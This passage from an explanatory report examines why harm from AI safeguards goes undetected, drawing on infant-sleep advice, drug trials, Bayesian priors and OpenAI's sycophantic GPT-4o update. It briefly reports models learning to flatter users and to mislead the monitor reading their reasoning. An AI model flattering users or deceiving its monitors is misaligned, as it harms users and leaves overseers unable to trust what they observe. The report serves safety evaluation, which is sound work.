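# Detecting unexpected harm from AI safeguards believed to be safe

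## Why harm from a safeguard is easy to miss

A safeguard is any change people make to an AI system to reduce harm, such as a training method, a classifier that blocks certain outputs, a refusal rule, a monitor, a prompt or a safety test. Some safeguards cause harm themselves, and a few may cause more than they prevent. This harm is hard to detect after release, partly for statistical reasons and partly because the people who install a safeguard expect it to help. That expectation affects what they measure, what they compare the safeguard with, and how much evidence they need before they believe it is harmful. Medicine has faced the same problem for longer and has better records of the resulting harm.

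### Advice on infant sleep

From the mid-1950s to the 1980s, many childcare writers, hoping to protect babies, told parents to lay them on their front to sleep. Benjamin Spock recommended back sleeping in *Baby and Child Care* in 1955 but front sleeping in 1956. In the 1958 edition, he argued that a baby on its back is more likely to choke on vomit and may flatten its head by always turning it the same way. Front sleeping turned out to be a major cause of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), the sudden, unexplained death of a baby.

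In *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome*, Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues (2005) reviewed 83 childcare texts and 40 studies to establish when the danger of front sleeping could have been recognised. They used cumulative meta-analysis, which pools all the results published up to a given year and then adds each later study in turn until the pooled estimate rules out "no difference". The estimate is an odds ratio, which is the odds of front against back sleeping among the babies who died, divided by the same odds among healthy babies. For a death this rare, it is close to the ratio of the death rates for front and back sleepers. By 1970, two studies gave a pooled odds ratio of 2.93 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 7.47), which ruled out no difference. Some investigators had grouped side and back sleepers together as "not front", which blurs the contrast. The comparison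 of front with "not front" sleeping became statistically significant only in 1986, after five studies.

Between 1970 and 1986 nobody published a study of sleeping position, although researchers had data. A British team collected its cases in 1976–1979 but didn't publish until 1988, and an American team collected its cases in 1978–1979 but didn't publish until 1992. Froggatt, who had run one of the two early studies, doubted his own finding because it held for the baby's usual sleeping position but not for the position in which the baby was found dead. Bergman found that 85% of the victims in a large US study were on their front, but claimed, without reporting any control data, that other babies in the community slept the same way. In Britain the recorded rate of SIDS rose, and doctors attributed the rise to relabelling, because SIDS had only become a registrable cause of death in 1971. Beal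 published the first overview of the evidence in 1988. The British "Back to Sleep" campaign followed in November 1991, and the American Academy of Pediatrics changed its advice in 1992, as *The changing concept of sudden infant death syndrome* (2005) records. SIDS then fell by 50–70% in many countries.

Gilbert and colleagues estimate 11,000 excess deaths in England and Wales between 1974 and 1991, nearly 12 a week, and at least 50,000 in the United States, the rest of Europe and Australasia. The figure for England and Wales is crude, as they acknowledge. It assumes that SIDS after the first month of life would have stayed at 0.6 per 1,000 live births, the rate in the year after the campaign, and so attributes every death above that rate to the advice. The evidence available by 1970 was also slightly weaker than that date suggests, because one of the two studies had not yet published separate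 results for back and side sleepers. Its author, Carpenter, published them in 1972 as a histogram and gave the reviewers the figures. A careful reader in 1970 would have had grounds for suspicion but not much more. Gilbert and colleagues also make the more modest claim that the next study would have been published, and suspicion would have been enough for that. The direction of the effect is no longer in doubt. *Sudden infant death syndrome prevention* cites adjusted odds ratios between 2.3 and 13.1 for front sleeping compared with back sleeping.

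If Spock's change of mind marks the start (a convenient date more than an exact one), the British delay splits like this:

| Part of the delay | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Until the data could show the harm | 1956 to 1970 | 14 years |
| Until someone looked at the data together | 1970 to 1988 | 18 years |
| Until someone acted | 1988 to 1991 | 3 years |

Detection delay is the time from the start of a harm to the moment someone recognises it, so here it ends in 1988, though the three years of inaction also led to deaths. Each part of the delay has its own remedy. Larger studies would have shortened the 14 years but not the 18, which called for someone whose job was to combine the results. Exposure also continues after the advice changes. About one-fifth of US mothers still lay infants to sleep in some position other than on the back, according to *Nonsupine Sleep Position Among US Infants*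 (Ding, Peng and colleagues, 2024).

### Why harm from AI safeguards escapes notice

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists safeguards that developers build into a model during training, controls that operate while people use it, and tools for tracing models and their output afterwards. It also lists known side effects. Training on human ratings can make a model flatter its users. Algorithms that suppress dangerous knowledge can affect other abilities. If developers train a model to write innocent-looking reasoning, the model can learn to mislead the monitor that reads it. Researchers found these effects because they looked for them. The report names the limited evidence on how safeguards perform across real-world uses as a key challenge for policymakers.

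Few people look for harm in something designed to prevent it. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains how OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model to recognise distress, calm the conversation and point people towards professional care. In the last of five steps, the company undertakes to "validate that the mitigations improved safety" and to iterate where needed. This is a sensible way to check for the intended benefit, but it is unlikely to detect a harm that the company did not identify in the first step, when it maps out the kinds of harm it will measure.

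The measure used to judge a safeguard successful then tends to become the only one used. OpenAI reports that model responses falling short of its desired behaviour became 65% to 80% less frequent, but it gives no figures on how users fared. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such a measure can miss. Since January 2026 California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. The audit consisted of 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, in which a simulated user disclosed such thoughts and then turned down each referral, up to ten times. Every conversation contained a referral, 99.7% of them in the first reply, so by that standard all 17 chatbots look close to perfect. But the average number of refusals through which a chatbot kept recommending outside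 help ranged from 0.01 to 9.94, and in all five product lines with two versions, the newer one stopped sooner. Of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help, 2.0% included a question about what was keeping the user from seeking it.

None of this proves harm. The users were scripts, nobody knows how persistent a chatbot ought to be, and even the most persistent one, Gemini 3.7 Flash, asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies once the subject had changed. But a referral rate doesn't measure what happens to people afterward, so it could stay at 100% even if they came to harm. Similarly, in the CAST trial, drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats raised deaths, which could not be detected by counting irregular heartbeats.

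A third difficulty is that when a company changes its default model for everyone, it has no comparison group still using the old one. OpenAI measured its improvement in live traffic against the version of GPT-5 from two months earlier. The users, the season and the news also change over such a period, so the model may not account for the whole difference.

When users choose whether to adopt a safeguard, their choices can also hide its harm, as the sleep studies illustrate. Families who follow health advice tend to have lower risks for other reasons. When the advice was to lay babies on their front, low-risk families did so, and their low background risk hid part of the harm. The pooled odds ratio from that period is 2.95. After the advice was reversed, the families who still laid babies on their front were more often high-risk, and the odds ratio rose to 6.91. Gilbert and colleagues call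 this the "healthy adopter" effect, though they allow that biased reporting by bereaved parents could explain some of the gap. They warn that a weaker harm could be missed completely.

Serious outcomes are also rare, so harm takes longer to detect. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain some sign of suicidal thoughts or intent. These are warning signs, and the serious outcomes themselves are probably rarer. At such rates, small measurement errors can hide a real effect, and even the clinicians who rated the model's responses agreed only 71–77% of the time. Safety comparisons of rare outcomes also need large samples. With SIDS at 0.5–0.6 per 1,000 births, *Obstructive sleep apnea is position dependent in young infants* uses a simple calculation to estimate that a comparison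 would need more than 7,600 infants for front sleeping, where the odds ratio is 4.46, and over 76,000 for side sleeping, where it is 1.36.

### An invented example, and the terms it needs

This example and its numbers are hypothetical. A developer adds a safeguard to its chatbot. When a user shows signs of distress, the chatbot replies with a short message and a helpline number, then ends the conversation. Graders (people or models that label conversations as harmful or not) check 20,000 conversations a day. Without the safeguard, a serious bad outcome, such as a user coming to grave harm soon afterwards, follows 1 in 10,000 conversations. The safeguard doubles that rate, but the developer doesn't know this. For simplicity, the example assumes that the graders make no mistakes and learn of every outcome on the same day.

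*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (Ni and Yang, 2025) gives a reason such a rule might hurt people. It argues that a chatbot that has seemed attentive and then abruptly breaks off can leave a distressed person feeling rejected or ashamed, and less willing to seek help again. The argument draws on counselling theory and a handful of user reports, and the paper presents it as a hypothesis for others to test. It makes harm plausible but doesn't estimate its size, and the doubling here is purely an assumption.

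The *baseline rate* is how often the bad outcome occurs without the safeguard, here 1 in 10,000. Multiplying it by the number of conversations gives the *expected events*, which is 2 a day or 14 a week. The *rate ratio* is the rate with the safeguard divided by the rate without it. A value of 1 means no effect, and anything above 1 means harm. In the example it is 2, so the graders will see about 4 bad outcomes a day, or 28 a week. A safeguard that worked as hoped might have a rate ratio of 0.5, which would result in 7 a week.

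Four bad outcomes on one day should not alarm anybody much. Chance alone produces four or more on about one day in seven when the true average is 2. To say how far a count should move an opinion, statisticians use the *likelihood ratio*: how many times more probable the data are if the safeguard does harm than if it does not. Rare, independent events follow the Poisson distribution, in which the probability of seeing $n$ events when the average is $m$ equals $m^n e^{-m}/n!$. Put in $2E$ for a safeguard that doubles the rate and $E$ for one with no effect, where $E$ is the number of expected events, divide, and most of the formula cancels:

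$$\text{likelihood ratio} = 2^n e^{-E}$$

A day with 4 events against 2 expected gives a likelihood ratio of $16 \times 0.135$, or about 2.2. A day with only 2 events gives 0.54, which is mild evidence against harm.

What the developer should then believe depends on the *prior*, the probability they gave to harm before seeing the data. The *posterior* is the probability they give it afterwards. The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the safeguard doubles the rate and a 99% chance that it changes nothing. If the counts come in exactly at their true average, the developer's probability of harm changes as follows.

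| Days | Expected events | Events seen | Likelihood ratio | Probability of harm (prior 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.2 | 2% |
| 3 | 6 | 12 | 10 | 9% |
| 7 | 14 | 28 | 223 | 69% |

A developer who starts from a prior of exactly zero stays at zero in every row, since zero times 223 is still zero.

Many organisations would sooner have a fixed rule than a running opinion, and two numbers describe how good a rule is. The *false-alarm rate* is the probability that the rule ever signals harm when there is none. *Power* is the probability that it signals a harm of a given size when the harm is there. Suppose the rule is to look once, after the first day, and to raise the alarm at 5 or more bad outcomes. Its false-alarm rate is 5.3% and its power against a doubling is 37%, so it misses the harm more often than it catches it. If the developer waits a week instead and sets the bar at 21,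 the false-alarm rate is 4.8% and the power 93%. (Both calculations assume a single look. Checking again every day raises the false-alarm rate unless the bar rises too.)

A week of data would therefore probably be enough to show the harm, and the safeguard would cause 14 extra bad outcomes in that time. But the harm continues until somebody looks at the outcomes and changes the rule. Suppose the developer's dashboard shows the share of distressed users who received the helpline number, which is always 100%. Nobody compares outcomes until a quarterly review on day 90, and the decision to change the rule takes another 30 days. By then the safeguard has caused 240 extra bad outcomes, 226 of them after the first week.

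## Deciding how likely harm is before looking

The developer in the invented example has a prior probability of harm before the first bad outcome comes in, even if nobody writes it down. A team that builds no way to notice harm has in effect set this prior to zero, which rules out detection. A team that demands overwhelming proof looks much the same from outside, but it has in effect set a very small prior, which delays detection by days or weeks.

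### A prior with no room for harm

As the first section showed, no data can move a prior of zero. Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law* says that only what logic can prove true or false should get a probability of 1 or 0. The statistician Dennis Lindley advised people to "leave a little probability for the moon being made of green cheese", as quoted in Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule*. He called this principle Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who pleaded with the Church of Scotland in 1650 to think it possible that it was mistaken.

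Some experts hold one-sided priors, which give harm little or no probability. In *Bayesian Approaches to Randomized Trials*, Spiegelhalter, Freedman and Parmar (1994) report how nine clinicians answered a questionnaire about CHART, an intensive course of radiotherapy for head and neck cancer. Each clinician divided 100% of their belief among the possible differences in two-year disease-free survival. On average they gave 8% to CHART being worse than standard treatment, but six of the nine gave it zero. The statisticians averaged the nine answers, which preserved the minority's doubt. With the geometric mean, the other method they describe, a zero from just one clinician would have made the combined probability of harm zero.

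Suppose the developer of the distress safeguard thinks like the six, and considers only rate ratios of 1 or below. One way to write this down is a half-normal prior on the logarithm of the rate ratio, $\theta$. Take a bell curve centred on 0 (no effect) with a standard deviation of 0.5, and keep only the half on the side of benefit. The mean rate ratio under this prior is 0.70, so the developer expects to prevent about 30% of the bad outcomes. Ten days later the expected events are 20 and the graders have seen 40. The posterior is

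$$p(\theta \mid \text{data}) \propto e^{40\theta - 20e^{\theta}} \times e^{-2\theta^2}, \qquad \theta \le 0$$

where the first factor is the Poisson likelihood of 40 events and the second is the half-normal curve. The product rises all the way up to $\theta = 0$, where the prior cuts it off, so the probability piles up against that edge. The posterior mean rate ratio is about 0.96, and 95% of the probability lies between 0.88 and 1. The developer would report a small benefit with a reassuringly narrow interval, when the safeguard has doubled the rate. If the safeguard had no effect, a count of 40 or more would have a probability of about 5 in 100,000.

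If the graders had seen exactly 20 events, the same prior would have given a mean of 0.85. Ten days of doubled harm can therefore only shrink the reported benefit from 15% to 4%. If the prior were the whole bell curve instead of half of it, the same 40 events would give a mean of about 1.9.

Collecting more data does not correct the error caused by the one-sided prior. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that when the truth may lie outside the model, the posterior in large samples concentrates on a set of values that depends on the model, the values the prior allows and the process that generates the data. The set can contain several values, and the posterior need not converge to any one of them. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, showed that under certain conditions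 the posterior concentrates around the allowed values nearest the truth, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average log likelihood ratio between the truth and the candidate. Here the nearest allowed value is a rate ratio of exactly 1. After 100 days, with 400 events against 200 expected, the developer's estimate would be 0.995. The developer would be almost certain that the safeguard does nothing, even though it causes two extra bad outcomes a day.

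Few people would deliberately choose a half-normal prior. Teams get the same result less visibly, for instance by using a one-sided test that can detect only benefit, or by reporting "harms prevented" and rounding negative totals up to zero.

### Checking the prior against the data

The statistician George Box proposed a check for this kind of mistake in 1980, and Spiegelhalter and colleagues recommend it for trials. Before looking at the result, the analyst uses the prior to calculate how probable each possible result is, which gives the predictive distribution. The analyst then adds up the probabilities of all results that were no more probable than the one that occurred. A very small total indicates prior-data conflict, meaning that someone who believed the prior should be very surprised by the result.

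A count of 40 or more has a probability of about 4 in a million under the half-normal prior. Under the full bell curve, the probability is about 10%, so such a count would not be surprising. Priors with a cut-off have no convenient formula for this check, but it can be done by simulation. Each run draws a rate ratio from the prior, then draws a count using that ratio. The share of runs in which the count reaches 40, out of a few million, estimates the probability.

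Spiegelhalter and colleagues apply the check to a British trial of neutron therapy for pelvic cancer. Before seeing any results, ten clinicians and physicists put the probability that neutrons were worse than conventional radiotherapy at 28% on average, though their overall prior slightly favoured benefit. After 59 deaths, the death rate on neutrons was about 1.5 times that on conventional treatment, and the investigators stopped recruiting. The check gave 0.14 for the clinicians' prior, which indicates some disagreement with the data but no real conflict. Because the prior already allowed for harm, the data could shift it without a separate test.

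The check can't identify the cause of a conflict. A wrong baseline rate, or graders who have become stricter, could also produce 40 events when 20 were expected. Spiegelhalter and colleagues deliberately don't prescribe a response to a conflict, because the right one depends on the circumstances. The team that is surest of its safeguard also sees the least reason to run the check, so before release the developer should schedule it and name the person who will do it.

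### How long a small prior delays detection

Any prior above zero gives way eventually, and in the example the time this takes has a simple formula. The likelihood ratio from the first section, $2^n e^{-E}$, has the logarithm $n \ln 2 - E$. If the safeguard really doubles the rate, $n$ is on average $2E$, and the log likelihood ratio grows by

$$2\ln 2 - 1 = 0.386$$

for each expected event. (This is also the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a doubling and no effect.) A posterior probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. Starting from a prior probability $p$, the log likelihood ratio has to cover the distance from the prior log odds to $\ln 19$, so the number of expected events needed is

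$$E = \frac{\ln 19 + \ln\frac{1-p}{p}}{0.386}$$

A doubling adds one extra bad outcome for each expected one, so $E$ is also the number of extra bad outcomes that occur before the developer is 95% sure.

| Prior probability of a doubling | Expected events needed | Days in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 7.6 | 4 |
| 1 in 10 | 13 | 7 |
| 1 in 100 | 19.5 | 10 |
| 1 in a million | 43 | 22 |
| 1 in a billion | 61 | 31 |
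| 0 | no number is enough | never |

Each tenfold cut in the prior probability of harm delays detection by about six expected events, or three days. Because the delay grows only logarithmically as the prior shrinks, even near-certainty that a safeguard is safe adds only a modest delay. A prior of zero, however, has log odds of minus infinity, and Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* points out that only infinitely strong evidence could raise those to a finite value.

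A developer who thinks the chance of harm is one in a million, but updates every day, would be convinced of the harm by about day 22. The developer in the first section, with a 1% prior and a quarterly review, finds out on day 90, so infrequent review delays detection more than a very low prior does.

These times are averages. With a 1% prior, 20 days of data would still fall short of 95% about one time in ten because the counts happened to be low. The times also depend heavily on the size of the harm. For a rate ratio of $r$, each expected event adds $r \ln r - r + 1$ to the log odds on average, provided the developer is testing for that same $r$. At $r = 1.5$ this is 0.108, so a 1% prior needs 70 expected events, or 35 days. At $r = 1.2$ it is 0.019, so the same prior needs about 400 expected events, or 200 days. By then the smaller harm has caused 80 extra bad outcomes, four times as many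 as the doubling would have caused before anyone recognised it.

### Base rates from medicine and online experiments

A prior is easier to defend if it starts from how often similar measures have turned out badly. *Bayesian methods in HTA*, a review of Bayesian methods in health technology assessment (evaluating treatments for health services), warns that personal priors are biased in predictable ways and says that anyone using a prior should state the evidence for it.

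In *A decade of reversal*, Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013) read every original article that one leading medical journal published between 2001 and 2010. Of these, 363 tested an established practice. In 146 of them (40.2%), the practice was no better than a lesser therapy, which the review counts as a reversal. Another 138 (38.0%) reaffirmed the practice, and the rest were inconclusive. The 40% figure is not a rate of harm, because an expensive treatment that works no better than a cheap one counts as a reversal even if it injures nobody. The share of reversals among all established practices could well be lower, because researchers may be more likely to test practices they already doubt and a leading journal may prefer surprising results.

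Online experiments come closer to measuring harm. *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (Kohavi, Crook and colleagues, 2009) describes changes that teams designed to improve a particular measure and tested on a random share of users. About a third of the changes improved the measure, a third had no clear effect and a third made it worse. Teams may test mainly the ideas they are unsure of, but Kohavi and colleagues argue that this explains less than people think, since Amazon commonly tests every new feature and still succeeds less than half the time. When more than 200 Microsoft staff tried to predict the results of eight experiments, each with three possible answers, they got 2.3 right on average, compared with the 2.7 expected from random guessing.

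The same paper describes how long a team can take to notice damage from a change launched to everyone. Office Online replaced a yes/no rating with five stars and lost over 80% of its responses, and the team took eight months to detect the problem, analyse it and replace the new version. The authors think the chance that anyone would notice a 3% drop and undo the feature is tiny.

Base rates also affect how likely an alarm is to be correct. Kohavi calculates in *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* that a statistically significant improvement is real 89% of the time if a third of ideas work, but only 3.1% of the time if one in 500 does. The same arithmetic applies to the weekly rule in the first section, which had a false-alarm rate of 4.8% and a power of 93%. If one safeguard in 100 doubled the rate and the others had no effect, 16% of alarms would be correct. If one in ten doubled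 it, 68% would be correct.

These numbers may not carry over directly to AI safeguards. The web figures count any measurable worsening, and most such changes are small, so a one-in-three chance of making something slightly worse does not imply anything close to a one-in-three chance of doubling grave harm. But the Microsoft experiments scored each change on the measure it was designed to improve, so their base rate leaves out harm elsewhere, such as the harm from the helpline message in the example. Developers also test many safeguards before release, which should remove some of the bad ones, but only those whose harm shows up in the tests.

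It seems defensible to assume about a 10% chance that a safeguard will noticeably worsen a serious outcome, and perhaps a 1% chance that it will double the rate of that outcome. These figures are judgements, and the evidence could support ones several times higher or lower, but not one in a million. A developer that tests its safeguards against a control group could make a better estimate by recording how many made things worse, including those it never released.

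### Sceptical, enthusiastic and mixture priors

People who disagree about a safeguard will not agree on one prior. Spiegelhalter and colleagues suggest running the analysis with several, which they call a "community of priors", and seeing who is convinced by the data. There are standard methods for constructing two of these priors.

The *sceptical prior* expresses doubt that the treatment has much effect in either direction. It is a bell curve centred on no effect, narrow enough to leave only a 5% probability of a benefit as large as the designers hope for. In a trial with a 5% significance level and 90% power, this prior is equivalent to having already run a quarter of the trial and found no difference. The *enthusiastic prior* has the same width but is centred on the hoped-for benefit, leaving a 5% probability of harm. If the developer in the example hopes to halve the bad outcomes, and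 the counts equal their true average, the probability of any harm (a rate ratio above 1) changes as follows.

| Time | Events seen / expected | Sceptic | Enthusiast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | none | 50% | 5% |
| Day 3 | 12 / 6 | 95% | 71% |
| Day 7 | 28 / 14 | 99.8% | 98% |

The enthusiast reaches 95% on about day 6, three days after the sceptic. Spiegelhalter and colleagues would stop a trial only once the data were strong enough to convince someone whose prior belief opposed the result. That person is the sceptic when the data suggest an effect, good or bad, and the enthusiast when they suggest little or no effect. When nearly everyone in the company believes in a safeguard, the person who resists a finding of harm is more likely to be an enthusiast, so the enthusiast's answer is worth calculating too. In the example, waiting for the enthusiast to agree before acting would mean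 about six more bad outcomes.

Early results can outweigh an enthusiastic prior. Misonidazole, a drug that doctors hoped would strengthen radiotherapy, caused serious nerve damage. After 108 events in the head and neck cancer trial, even the enthusiastic prior left only a 1.6% probability of a benefit large enough to justify the side effects. Britain's Medical Research Council had ended the trial at that point without using any Bayesian method, and the later calculation supports its decision.

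A *mixture prior* combines several opinions, each with a weight. As data come in, each weight grows or shrinks according to how well that opinion predicted them. An opinion can be a single exact value, which statisticians call a lump. For example, a developer might give 90% to the safeguard halving the rate of harm, 9% to no effect and 1% to a doubling. If the safeguard in fact doubles the rate, the weight on doubling should grow as data accumulate.

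| Day | Halves the rate | No effect | Doubles the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 58% | 34% | 8% |
| 3 | 2% | 46% | 52% |
| 7 | 0% | 4% | 96% |

In the first section, a developer also gave 1% to a doubling, but put the other 99% on no effect, and was only 69% sure of harm on day 7. The optimist here is 96% sure on the same evidence. The optimist's bold prediction of benefit fails within a few days, leaving harm and no effect, which started at odds of 1 to 9 for the optimist and 1 to 99 for the developer. So confidence that a safeguard works delays the recognition of harm less than confidence that it is at worst useless. People seldom examine the second belief because it sounds modest.

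The mixture is probably the most practical choice for a safeguard. It lets the team record its optimism honestly while reserving a stated probability for harm, and anyone can see which opinion the data favor. However, somebody has to choose its components. If the mixture represents harm only as a doubling, a rise of 20% may look like no effect, so the probability for harm should be spread over a range of sizes.

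### Favourable evidence from an earlier trial: VEST

The hardest case for a prior is real evidence of benefit that later data contradict. The drug vesnarinone strengthened the heartbeat in patients with heart failure. In *Effects of vesnarinone on morbidity and mortality in patients with heart failure*, Feldman, Bristow and colleagues (1993) gave 239 patients 60 mg a day and 238 a placebo for six months. Thirteen patients died on the drug and 33 on placebo (DeMets, Pocock and Julian, 1999). Feldman and colleagues estimated that the drug reduced the risk of death by 62% (95% confidence interval 28% to 80%), and patients taking it also reported a better quality of life. But the trial had begun with a third group on 120 mg, and the investigators had to stop assigning patients to it because too many were dying, with 16 deaths compared with 6 on placebo.

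The US Food and Drug Administration required a larger trial, VEST. Patients and cardiologists were keen, and 3,833 patients soon joined, taking 30 mg, 60 mg or a placebo. Deaths on 60 mg began to exceed those on placebo. Eventually a benefit became extremely unlikely, but the results had not yet crossed the boundary for harm. The monitoring board, the independent committee that sees interim results by group, met more often and let the trial continue, partly because the earlier trial's results had favored the drug. It used Bayesian methods to weigh the two trials. The results crossed the boundary just as the trial reached its planned number of placebo deaths. By the end, 292 of 1,275 patients on 60 mg had died, compared with 242 of 1,283 on placebo, and there were 268 deaths in the 30 mg group.

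The probability that 60 mg raises mortality depends on how much weight the earlier trial gets. A rough calculation treats the deaths as Poisson counts per patient and starts from a flat prior, which favours no value of the log rate ratio over another. With VEST alone, the probability is about 99%. Including all the deaths and patients from the earlier trial lowers it to about 90%, and counting each earlier patient as a fraction of a patient gives values in between.

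| Weight given to the earlier trial | Probability that 60 mg raises mortality |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| One quarter | 98% |
| One half | 96% |
| Full | 90% |

The earlier trial had only 46 deaths to VEST's 534 in these two groups, yet at full weight it makes the remaining doubt about seven times larger. Its influence would have been greater still during the trial. If the deaths in VEST had built up in a constant ratio, then at the halfway point VEST alone would have given a 94% probability of harm, and adding the earlier trial would have cut this to little more than 60%. (The calculation ignores differences in follow-up between the trials, so it is a guide to sizes and no more.)

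There are still good reasons to use such evidence. The earlier trial was randomised, tested the same drug at the same dose in the same disease, and provided the best information available when VEST began. Earlier trials can also predict later results accurately. Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe a beta-blocker trial whose designers used five European trials to predict a 28% reduction in deaths, and then found exactly 28%. Early signs of harm also sometimes reverse. In ISIS-1, a trial of the heart drug atenolol, the early difference in deaths was two standard deviations against the drug, but the full trial of 16,000 patients found a 15% reduction in mortality, so stopping at the first bad sign would have meant discarding a useful treatment.

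The reasons for discounting are stronger in this case. A result like a 62% cut in deaths, based on 46 events, tends to shrink when a trial is repeated, and researchers ran VEST because the result was so striking, which makes an overestimate more likely. The trial followed patients for only six months. The results at the two doses also contradicted each other. A letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *Vesnarinone for heart failure* (1994), made this objection before the VEST results came out, and asked for the deaths at both doses to be combined. Combining the published counts gives 29 deaths among 326 patients on the drug and 33 among 238 on placebo. The reduction falls from about 60% to 36% and is no longer statistically significant. Other heart failure drugs also had a poor record. Milrinone improved heart function and exercise ability, but in the PROMISE trial, published in 1991,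 168 patients died on it, compared with 127 on placebo.

Spiegelhalter and colleagues advise against using earlier results unchanged as the prior, because this treats past and present patients as interchangeable. They suggest moving the earlier estimate towards no effect, widening its uncertainty, or both. For vesnarinone, a weight of a quarter to a half for the earlier results seems fair, though nobody can derive the figure from the data.

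An AI developer's favourable earlier evidence usually comes from tests before release, which resemble real use less closely than Feldman's trial resembled VEST. OpenAI's figures on ChatGPT's replies to distressed users, for example, deserve little weight as evidence about what happens to those users afterwards. A randomised pilot that counted serious outcomes among real users would deserve much more. In either case the developer should fix the weight before release, because someone who chooses it after seeing 40 bad outcomes where 20 were expected can pick whichever weight keeps the safeguard running.

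## Choosing outcomes that could show harm

The developer can update a sensible prior only by counting something that changes when people come to harm. In the invented example, the dashboard's helpline figure is 100% whether the safeguard helps or hurts, so its likelihood ratio is always 1 and it gives no reason to change any prior.

Delivery of the helpline number is a *surrogate outcome*, an easily measured substitute for the outcome that matters. Teams like surrogates because they are quick, cheap and plentiful. But a surrogate is safe to rely on only if the safeguard affects the outcome that matters entirely through the surrogate. Irregular heartbeats did not meet this condition in the CAST trial.

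A surrogate can mislead even when it does some good. Suppose the helpline number by itself prevents a fifth of the bad outcomes, and the abrupt ending of the conversation multiplies them by 2.5. The rate ratio is then

$$0.8 \times 2.5 = 2$$

A study of helpline numbers alone would correctly find a benefit, and the developer would still be running a safeguard that doubles the harm.

### From the surrogate to the harm

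Before releasing a safeguard, its developer can use a short written exercise to choose measures that could show harm. The developer writes down the outcome that matters, the surrogate now in use, and every way the safeguard could worsen the outcome while the surrogate holds steady or improves. The developer then chooses one measure for each of those ways. Listing them is the hard part. It helps to ask what users do after the safeguard acts, because most surrogates don't cover anything past that point. Someone who did not design the safeguard will probably write a longer list.

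In the example, the outcome is grave harm to a user, whether or not that user told the chatbot about their distress. Ni and Yang hypothesize that an abrupt ending feels like rejection, which suggests what people might do afterwards.

| What the user may do | What the dashboard shows | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Stop telling the chatbot about distress | 100%, of fewer people | Distress reported in a survey of randomly chosen users, set against the number of disclosures |
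| Leave | 100% | Share of users who stay away for a week after the message |
| Turn to a worse source, such as a forum that encourages self-harm | 100% | A follow-up question about where they went, for users who agreed to it |

A change in any of these measures could also have a harmless explanation. Someone who stays away may have called the helpline and be better off. Fewer disclosures may mean fewer distressed people. The follow-up question is the weakest of the three, since the users harmed most are the least likely to answer it. So the developer should still count serious outcomes among all users, and use these measures as early warnings or to explain a change in that count.

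### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A clear recent example of a misleading surrogate in AI is a product update rather than a safeguard. In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that turned out to be sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial alone. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's answers and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. One of the changes added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which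 had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, the offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions, generally looked good. In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for a while and its researchers were studying related problems. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI released the new version on the basis of the evaluation and A/B test results, despite the testers' impression, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

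| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Rollout begins |
| Friday 25 April | Rollout complete |
| Sunday 27 April | The problem is clear to OpenAI; late that night it changes the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model |
| Monday 28 April | Full rollback begins and takes about 24 hours |

Detection therefore took about three days, which is still a lot of exposure for a product with 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Neither statement includes an estimate of how many people the update harmed.

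A safeguard can fail in the same way. People expected an improvement, the surrogate (users' approval) pointed to one, and nobody measured the route by which approval could rise while users fared worse. The test also had the same bias as the training, because user ratings helped to shape the model and the A/B test then used ratings, preferences and usage to evaluate it. If users reward flattery, both scores go up, so the test could not expose the problem. A safeguard team repeats this mistake when it trains a model on one grader's verdicts and then evaluates it with the same grader. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) warn in the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* that human feedback can be inconsistent, systematically flawed or incomplete.

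Three days is probably close to the best case, because anyone could see the flattery in a single reply, and user feedback was among the signals OpenAI watched that weekend. An individual user could not notice the rate of a harm rising from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000.

OpenAI has since committed to adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, and blocking launches on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good. The last seems the most valuable, because it could stop a harm that nobody has written a test for. Long-term satisfaction is still a surrogate, since people can stay content with a chatbot that is bad for them.

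### Safeguards that distort their own measure

Approval was already a biased measure before the update. A safeguard can also make a measure that used to work unreliable. Suppose 200 of the 20,000 daily conversations would contain a disclosure of distress without the safeguard, and an average of 1.5 of the 2 daily bad outcomes would follow those conversations. With the safeguard, some users learn not to disclose distress.

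| Average per day | Without the safeguard | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a disclosure | 200 | 120 |
| Bad outcomes after a disclosure | 1.5 | 1 |
| Bad outcomes after other conversations | 0.5 | 3 |
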